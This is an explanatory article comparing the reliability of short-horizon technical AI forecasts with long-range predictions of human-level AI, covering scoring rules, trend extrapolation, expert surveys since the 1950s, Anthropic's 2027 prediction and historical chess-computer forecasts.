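# How reliable short-horizon technical forecasts about advanced AI are, compared with long-range predictions

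## Short-horizon forecasts, long-range predictions and how they are scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two groups. Some concern an engineering quantity that anyone can look up a year or two later, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the best score on a test. Others, often made decades ahead, concern the arrival of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the tasks people do. Planners use both, but only the first group has much of a track record.

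The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) for both short-horizon and long-range forecasts. In late 2025 it asked what accuracy the best AI system would reach in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert answered 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the score the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. The miss is a little less dramatic than it looks, because the set has only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment under the post. By that count, GPT-5.2 solved five problems, while the forecast implied about two.

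In April and May 2026 the organisers asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It may be decades before anyone can score these forecasts.

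The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and when it can be checked. It is about a year for the coding question and about 24 years for the median AGI date. Resolution means settling a forecast question by its outcome, under rules fixed beforehand. A published score resolves the coding question, while something closer to a vote resolves the AGI question.

A short-horizon technical forecast concerns a measurable engineering quantity up to about three years ahead. A long-range prediction looks ten or more years ahead, and anything in between is medium-range. These boundaries are conventions, and there is no agreed definition of long-range forecasting, according to the EA Forum topic page *Long-range forecasting*. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) also starts the long range at ten years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose studies of expert political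 forecasts Muehlhauser draws on heavily, used "long-term" mostly for three to five years, which counts as medium-range here.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts on yes-or-no questions are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 50% every time always scores 0.25, while one who states probabilities at random will average 0.33, as the forecasting platform Metaculus points out.

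The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when the forecast p equals the true chance q, so exaggerating worsens the average score. The second term remains however honest the forecaster is. If q is 70%, a forecaster who knew the chance exactly would still average 0.21. One who said 90% would average 0.25, the same as one who said 50%.

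Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a set of events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should occur. Measuring this takes many resolved questions, and the arrival of human-level AI will provide at most one. Forecasters who pick their own questions can also easily look very well calibrated without being informative, as in Muehlhauser's example of someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads.

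This makes a single score hard to interpret. Metaculus scored its community's combined forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and got 0.207, which is better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would, on average, score worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability was between about 30% and 70%, so the score depends on both the forecasters' skill and the questions' difficulty. For questions about a quantity or a date, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of every possible question of the form "will the value be below x?". The community scored 0.096 on 88 quantity and date questions, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. An even spread is a weak baseline, because few people who had seen last year's figure would forecast that way.

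Forecasts should therefore be compared with a baseline, a simple mechanical forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues", which a forecaster should beat. In a survey of what 2025 would bring in AI, the median respondent expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, to end the year at 88%. It ended at 80.9%, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* counts as fairly close. But judging by the numbers in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 71.7% when about two thirds of the ranked forecasters answered. Repeating that score would have missed by 9.2 points, compared with 7.1 for the median forecast. The median forecast was far more informative on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it was 40% and missed by less than one point,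 while repeating o3's 24% would have missed by nearly 17.

This comparison is mostly unavailable for long-range predictions. Muehlhauser looked for a track record in past long-range forecasting exercises and found that they rarely allowed comparison with a baseline, forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and many statements were too vague to score.

### Two curves

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past values of a quantity and extending it to predict future values. In AI the quantity is often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Another is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. It improves when researchers find better methods, but companies often keep these to themselves, which makes it harder for outsiders to forecast. A third is the best score on a benchmark,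 a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum, after which it can no longer measure much progress.

Compute grows without any obvious ceiling in the short run, and forecasters usually describe it with an exponential:

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

Here x0 is the value today, t is the time from now, and d is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale the growth is a straight line, so fitting it to past data mostly means estimating one slope. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. (Language models drafted most of that RAND report, and its human authors checked it.) At fourfold a year, compute doubles every six months. That makes six doublings in three years, so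 the forecast is 2⁶ = 64 times today's compute.

Growth of sixfold a year multiplies the starting amount by 216 over three years, a bit over three times the 64 that fourfold growth gives. Over ten years, the two rates give about 60 million and about one million. A disagreement about the growth rate that hardly matters to someone planning three years ahead therefore becomes a factor of almost 60, even though the rate stays constant in both cases. How fast the errors of real forecasts grow has to be measured separately.

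A percentage score can't double forever. Its usual curve is the S-shaped logistic:

s(t) = L / (1 + (L/x0) · 2^(−t/d))

L is the ceiling. Early on, when the score is far below L, the second term in the denominator is much bigger than 1. If we drop the 1, L cancels, leaving x0 · 2^(t/d), which is the exponential again. So the early part of the curve contains almost no information about where it will level off. The table uses a score that starts at about 1% and at first doubles every six months.

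| Years from start | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 64.0 | 39.0 | 28.1 |
| 5 | 1,024.0 | 91.1 | 47.7 |

After a year the two logistic curves differ by about a tenth of a point, which is too little to detect in real benchmark data. After five years they differ by more than 43 points. Until growth visibly slows, the forecaster has to assume a ceiling, and 100% is sometimes too high because some benchmark questions have faulty answers. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters reasoned that scores were on the steep part of the S-curve and would keep rising until they saturated at around 90%. Scores stopped at 80.9%, and Epoch AI ran many models on the test and found that together they had solved only 87% of the problems. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning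 tasks where a score of 1 matches human experts, the theoretical maximum is about 1.82. Some respondents forecast higher scores than that, probably because they never considered that there was a maximum.

### Horizon and target

Short-horizon forecasts tend to have narrow, measurable targets, while long-range ones tend to have broad, vague targets. Sarma and colleagues contrast a question about whether a system will pass 90% on a named benchmark by a given year with one about when systems will reach human-level general intelligence, and warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on the first kind of question and badly calibrated on the second. If so, a difference in accuracy between short and long forecasts could be due to the horizon, the target, or both.

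Forecasts can be near or far and narrow or broad, and all four combinations exist. For example, the LEAP question about next year's coding score is near and narrow.

Forecasts that are both near-term and broad have become common. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, less than two years away. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". The report scores its own predictions strictly, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), observes that this prediction comes without a definition, so it is unclear how anyone will score it, even over such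 a short horizon.

One long-range forecast with a narrow target is whether AI will, by 2040, solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. The answer could become "yes" at any time before the deadline but "no" only once it passes, and there should be little dispute about which it is. Experts still disagree about the odds despite the clear target. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. Muehlhauser lists a similar forecast from outside AI, made in 1972, that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked with a single measurement.

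The same list includes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. This is both far and broad, and the wording leaves unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that does well only on IQ tests. Most predicted dates for human-level AI are also far and broad, including those in Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's collection of past predictions. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* was puzzled that people keep asking whether long-range forecasting is feasible, when the answer is trivially yes for some targets and trivially no for others.

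The survey about 2025 roughly separates the two effects, because the same people forecast different targets, all about a year ahead. They were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, but they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Revenue can be measured precisely, so the narrowness of the target can't fully explain the difference in accuracy either. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for real-world effects than for benchmarks. This seems plausible, though the survey's starting figure for revenue was also out of date.

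For broad targets, the wording of the question alone can move the forecast by decades. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the year by which high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would have a 50% chance of existing. They answered 2042. When asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, they answered 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, and the researchers who ran the survey say it isn't clear why the gap is so large. A historian who later scores these forecasts will find the experts early or late, possibly by half a century, depending on which date is treated as their prediction.

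The opposite test, which keeps the target fixed and lengthens the horizon, is rarer because someone has to ask the question and then wait. Without it, people are tempted to extend a good record on near, narrow questions to far, broad ones. In the survey about 2025, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well on the 2025 questions, so a year of scored forecasts gave almost no reason to prefer either group's date. The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, reports this in the same post where it infers that the world is "naively" on track for 2030, because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI if they differ on how much the benchmarks measure.

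AI systems that make forecasts now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Researchers still have to find out how quickly that success declines on other kinds of question.

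## Predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s

Predictions of machines with human abilities are nearly as old as the computer. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing guessed that by 2000 a computer would fool questioners about 30% of the time in a short typed conversation. In 1955 John McCarthy, then a mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues applied for funding for a summer study there, and their proposal gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted ten people to spend two months of 1956 finding out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought the group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems that summer.

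The 1955 Dartmouth proposal by John McCarthy and his colleagues gave no date for human-level AI. It predicted a "significant advance" within one summer on broad problems such as getting machines to use language. That wording is loose enough that a sympathetic reader and a critic could disagree about whether the forecast came true. Participants came and went over the summer, and there was no joint breakthrough. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did bring a program that proved theorems in logic, but they had written most of it beforehand. Machines that could hold a useful conversation on almost any subject took more than sixty years. Bolder predictions soon followed, and by 1958 Simon and Newell expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years.

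### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predicted dates for AI with roughly human abilities. The dates came from a set of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected by searching the literature back to 1950.

Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, and the median for a group of experts. Some people had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, and he left those dates uncorrected because there were about as many of each. Phrases like "within thirty years" required a judgement call, since that could mean 30 years if read as a deadline or 15, the midpoint, if read as a range.

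Experts' dates often differed by fifty years, and seven of the 95 predictions were for after 2100. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 34 predictions. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes the work sound relevant, while the predictor is unlikely to look foolish before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the law.

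Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and the time between each prediction and its forecast date followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer predictions probably share the faults of the old ones. The failed predictions are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a prediction could only fail by 2012 if its date had passed. A 1995 prediction that AI would come in 2060, for example, could not have been among them.

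Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor predictions before looking at any data. According to the psychological research they draw on, experts judge well when a task repeats, can be broken into parts and allows objective analysis, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns this the next day, while someone who predicts human-level AI may never learn it. The only clearly favourable condition Armstrong and Sotala could identify was that everybody expects errors in this field.

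Experts are more likely to forecast well if they split up the problem, build an explicit model or make interim predictions they can check. Someone forecasting next year's training compute has most of these advantages from the start, which is a reason to trust short-horizon technical forecasts more, even without a track record.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from steady work and money, such as shrinking transistors, and people predict it fairly well. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet, which is why mathematicians seldom try to predict when a famous conjecture will be proved. Many predictors argued that AI would arrive once computers reached some measure of the brain's capacity. This argument treats AI as pure grind and works only if no new insight is needed, a premise the predictors often left out.

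### The spreadsheet error

The paper's most striking claim, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, came from misreading a column of data. The paper reported that about 34% of 62 expert predictions and 39% of 33 non-expert ones gave dates 16 to 25 years away. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. It had eight columns for how people had reached their predictions, and one of these, "expert authority", was marked for exactly 62 predictions and not for the other 33. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it.

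"Expert authority" seems to have included both experts who relied on intuition and laypeople who relied on experts. Experts who gave arguments were classed as non-experts. As a result, five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. The journalist Brad Darrach was classed as an expert, but the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not.

Grace did not reclassify all 95 predictions, but AI Impacts had an edited version of the data with people grouped by occupation. Armstrong used these groups for a new comparison.

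| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups look different, and people outside the field were the most pessimistic. He thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. That window is 50% wider than the original one but contains the same share of predictions, 36%, so the cluster seems weaker in the edited data.

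The correction doesn't remove the disagreement between experts or affect the argument about feedback, which didn't depend on the spreadsheet. If one expert says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one of them is badly wrong. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that the average of many such predictions might still be informative. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of human-level AI. When an interviewer asked about it, the researcher Pei Wang took the term to mean a machine that processes information on the same principles as people, while Nils Nilsson wanted to talk about machines that could do around 80% of human jobs.

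The same page describes two selection effects that make published dates too early. Optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who expect AI soon are more likely to announce it. AI Impacts' rough guess was that choosing predictors from an optimistic group could bring the median forward by around two decades, and that relying on volunteered statements instead of surveys could bring it forward by less than one. The table is consistent with the first effect, because AGI researchers, who had chosen to work on general intelligence, predicted it within 25 years much more often than other AI researchers did.

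A survey can avoid the second effect but still be subject to the first. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people working in AI, 72 of whom were participants in an AGI conference, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Grace has led four larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods. For the first, she and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21%) replied. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (the "every task" version of the question) within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

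| Year of survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead | Change from previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2 years earlier |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 12 years earlier |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 5 years earlier |

Researchers' predicted date for human-level AI came 27 years closer between 2016 and 2024, although only eight years had passed. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported in August 2022 that the date had barely changed since 2016. (Later papers put the 2022 figure at 2060.) The largest jump came in the next survey, after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Forecasts for the 2040s or 2050s may be, in large part, reactions to the latest products.

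The four groups of respondents also differed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026. Only about 10% of the people contacted replied, leaving 1,580 after the organisers removed those invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the organisers drew their list.

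In 2019, another team avoided this problem by resurveying some of the 2016 respondents. The respondents' combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant (*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022)). So there is no good evidence that individual researchers were steadily moving towards earlier dates before 2022.

The earlier surveys also had a gap between the dates for every task and for every occupation. The organisers put the two questions to different participants, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Those asked about occupations gave 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was about a century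 later in 2022 and 56 years later in 2024. Even when the definition stays the same, asking in different ways can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

### The nearer milestones

The same surveys also asked about narrower achievements, so readers can compare near and far forecasts from one panel. In 2016 the respondents thought 20 of 32 milestones were more likely than not to be reached within ten years, a period that ended in 2026. Many of those forecasts can therefore be checked, although some require judging whether a system is good enough.

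The 2016 respondents expected machines to write school essays worth a high grade by about 2026. Chatbots could do this by early 2023, about three years ahead of the forecast. The respondents gave 2024 for translating common languages about as well as an untrained bilingual person, which looks right or slightly late. They expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which was too early, since the fastest research robots that year managed 30 to 40 garments an hour. Errors of a few years are large for forecasts made six to ten years ahead, but three milestones are far too few to establish a general bias. These forecasts were in about the right decade, and it is too early to tell whether the forecasts of 2061 and 2098 will be.

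The researchers' revisions also suggest that many milestones were arriving early. In 2023 they gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 milestones than they had fourteen months before. Over the same period, their dates for human-level performance became 13 or 48 years earlier, depending on the question, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

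The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch, produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. By 2029 anyone will be able to check these forecasts. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025. It did not arrive, but that is very weak evidence about their skill, since a well-calibrated forecaster expects nine in ten such events not to happen.

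### Other panels, other definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 for AGI, and its experts gave 2050. Both medians assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Judging by the quartiles they gave, that happens in about 2057.

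The institute has had trouble with this type of question before. Its experts once predicted, on average, that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute originally reported this share of panellists as the probability of the scenario itself, and corrected it after criticism from the blogger titotal.

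Metaculus forecasts are much earlier. In July 2026 the site listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Weakly general AI has to pass a conversation test, do well on school-level mathematics and a language test, and learn an old video game. The second question adds harder conversation, knowledge and programming tests, and requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Both questions cover only particular tasks, so a system could do all of them and still be unable to do most people's jobs. These forecasts have also changed a great deal, and Sarma and colleagues write that they went from 50 years away to about five years from 2025.

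| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in mainly non-physical work | Panel agrees before 2100 | 2050 |
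| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | Same | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | System passes four tests | None | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | System passes harder tests, including robotics | None | 2032 |

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 said that AGI already exists. Cybernews defined AGI loosely, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Yet 52.4% of the same researchers thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

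### Why an unstable median is evidence

Nobody can score most of these dates yet, but the revisions already put a lower limit on the errors. Suppose that T is the year when the event happens, and that m₁ and m₂ are two medians that people gave for it at different times. Then

|T − m₁| + |T − m₂| ≥ |m₁ − m₂|

for any value of T. The 2016 and 2024 medians for every task are 19 years apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by nine and a half years or more. For every occupation, the 2022 and 2024 medians are 66 years apart, and at least one must be wrong by at least 33. The real errors could be much larger, and a median that never moved could also be wrong.

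Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, so revising a forecast isn't a fault. The 2016 respondents were also very uncertain, giving human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and only a 50% chance by 2061. It would have been a mistake to ignore that uncertainty and plan around 2061 as a firm date.

A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because someone who expects to give a higher probability next year should give a higher one now. All three revisions in the AI Impacts surveys brought the date for every task closer. If each direction were equally likely, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that researchers reacted too slowly. The evidence is slightly stronger because the median date should move later as the early years pass without news.

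The older predicted dates moved later over time. If people in every decade say that AI is about twenty years off, the predicted date moves one year later each year. Sarma and colleagues see the recent shift toward earlier dates as a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all shifted that way. This is reasonable, but the people behind all three saw the same new chatbots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

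### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will be easier to check because of its date. The company's statement to the government said such AI would match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In an earlier essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such a system would use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. He added that millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

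In late 2025 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this description into three abilities:

- AI can do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- In most relevant sciences, AI can do virtually all the research work at a given company that people could do remotely.
- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar work that people could do remotely.

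If AI systems obviously have none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, the prediction will have failed. The first ability should be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies.

Anthropic did not attach a probability to its prediction. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but its executives have also used weaker words, such as "could". Redwood Research assumed Anthropic meant about 50% and put its own estimate at 6%. At those probabilities, Anthropic's Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not the prediction comes true, while Redwood Research's will be 0.004 if it fails and 0.88 if it comes true. One outcome will not settle which of them is the better forecaster, particularly since a 50% forecast should fail half the time.

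Redwood Research therefore wanted earlier tests. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025. Redwood Research thinks this did not happen, though it calls the situation complicated. It also considers the share of code written by AI a poor measure. Anthropic's employees were reporting a speed-up of only 20 to 40% when AI was probably already writing most of their code.

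Anthropic had published few other testable predictions, so Redwood Research worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to the milestones that should come before it. On that timeline, by September 2026 research engineers should be working about five times faster, and AI should usually succeed at engineering tasks that take people many months. By December 2026, AI should be able to do virtually all research engineering. Anthropic never committed to these milestones.

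The main objection was that existing trends were too slow. The trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, implied that by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete 16-hour software tasks about half the time. Redwood Research expected even that to overstate their performance on ordinary work inside an AI company. Faster progress would need a large speed-up from AI-assisted research, or the kind of breakthrough that Redwood thought happened about once a decade. Redwood took more seriously the counterargument that AI had gone from almost useless to fairly good at independent software work in about 18 months, so another 18 months might be enough.

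Part of the objection has since weakened. In March 2026 METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, about nine months earlier than Redwood Research had extrapolated from the trend. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But people were still supervising this work, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and 26% is far from virtually all AI research.

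Anthropic's prediction is still unresolved. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems improve their successors, so it is a different event from the one Anthropic predicted. An intelligence explosion late in 2027 would also fall after Anthropic's predicted date.

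## Chess and Go: extrapolating playing strength

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. People had been forecasting this event for forty years by several methods, so we can compare forecasts made at many horizons with a known outcome, which is not yet possible for human-level AI.

In the best-known forecast, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon (1998) recalled in an email that they presented the forecast at an operations research meeting in 1957 and published it the next year. In the passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), they based it on the speed of research and on what computers could already do. They cited one computer that designed small electric motors, one that played a fair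 game of checkers, one that composed music, and several that could play rudimentary chess. They had no measure of playing strength and no past trend to extrapolate.

Newell and Simon's ten-year forecast was wrong by about thirty years. The program they wrote with Cliff Shaw needed more than an hour per move, according to Dr. Dobb's. By 1966, near the end of the ten years, the best program played only as well as an average tournament player.

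Sceptics did better over the next ten years. In 1968 David Levy, a strong chess player, bet John McCarthy £500 that no computer would beat him within a decade. The AI researcher Donald Michie took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy won the deciding match in 1978 by 4½ to 1½ (*Chess and Informatics*). Soon afterwards he told an interviewer that ten years earlier he would have called the idea of a computer champion nonsense, but was now sure there would be one "in due course" (Afflictor, *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*).

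### Rating points and levels of search

By then forecasters had a measure. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns results between players into a number. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%. A rating lead of 100 points raises the expected score to 64%, 200 points to 76%, 400 to 91% and 800 to 99%. After a game, each player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 2600 can be interpreted only relative to other players on the same list.

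Chess programs of this period looked ahead through a tree of possible moves and scored the positions at the ends of its branches. One level of the tree, a single move by one side, is a ply. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, explain that each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six if the program skips branches that can't affect its choice. In the 1970s programmers found that each extra ply also added about 200 rating points. A machine six times faster should therefore gain 200 points, and in general

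rating gain ≈ 200 · log₆(speed-up)

Doubling the speed should add about 77 points. Because computers were getting faster exponentially, the formula implies a straight line for ratings.

The 200-point figure came partly from experiments by Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle. He played versions of Belle that differed only in search depth against each other. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that each extra level of search added around 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, but less above that. Levy and Monty Newborn defended the figure with historical data showing that the best programs gained about 200 points between 1978 and 1989 for each level that faster hardware added. Grace finds this implausible because it would mean that better software contributed almost nothing in eleven years. Later estimates also suggest diminishing returns. According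 to *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), people thought in about 2004 that doubling a program's speed added 50 points, but ten years later the estimate was closer to 30.

Chess ratings rose fairly steadily, even though the causes are disputed. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, shows the best machines rising from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, an average of 46 points a year. Grace gives around 50 points a year over four decades and attributes roughly half to hardware, though her estimates of that share are very noisy. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined a Swedish rating list covering 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years, partly because the testers changed their computers.

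### Dating the champion's defeat

According to the Computer History Museum, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player. Two years later Levy extrapolated from chess programs' ratings for 1967 to 1985 and got a date of 1994. At a computer chess championship in Edmonton in 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players gave their estimates. Levy and Newborn printed both the extrapolation and the estimates in a 1991 book, and a reader summarised them in an online discussion, Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993).

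Hsu and his colleagues, who had built the chess machine Deep Thought, used the relation between speed and strength to predict how well its successor would play. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and had been performing at a rating above 2600. Its successor was to examine a billion, a bit over a thousand times as many, for which the formula gives a gain of nearly 800 points. They therefore projected a rating of 3400, 500 points above Kasparov's best, and thought the machine might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

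| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Date given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Impression of recent progress | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| Levy | 1986 | Trend in ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Edmonton survey, median | 1989 | Individual estimates | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Edmonton survey, mean | 1989 | Same, leaving out "never" | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy, in that survey | 1989 | Individual estimate | 2014 | 17 years late |
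| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Speed of planned machine | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Robert Hyatt | 1993 | Weaknesses in programs' judgement | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

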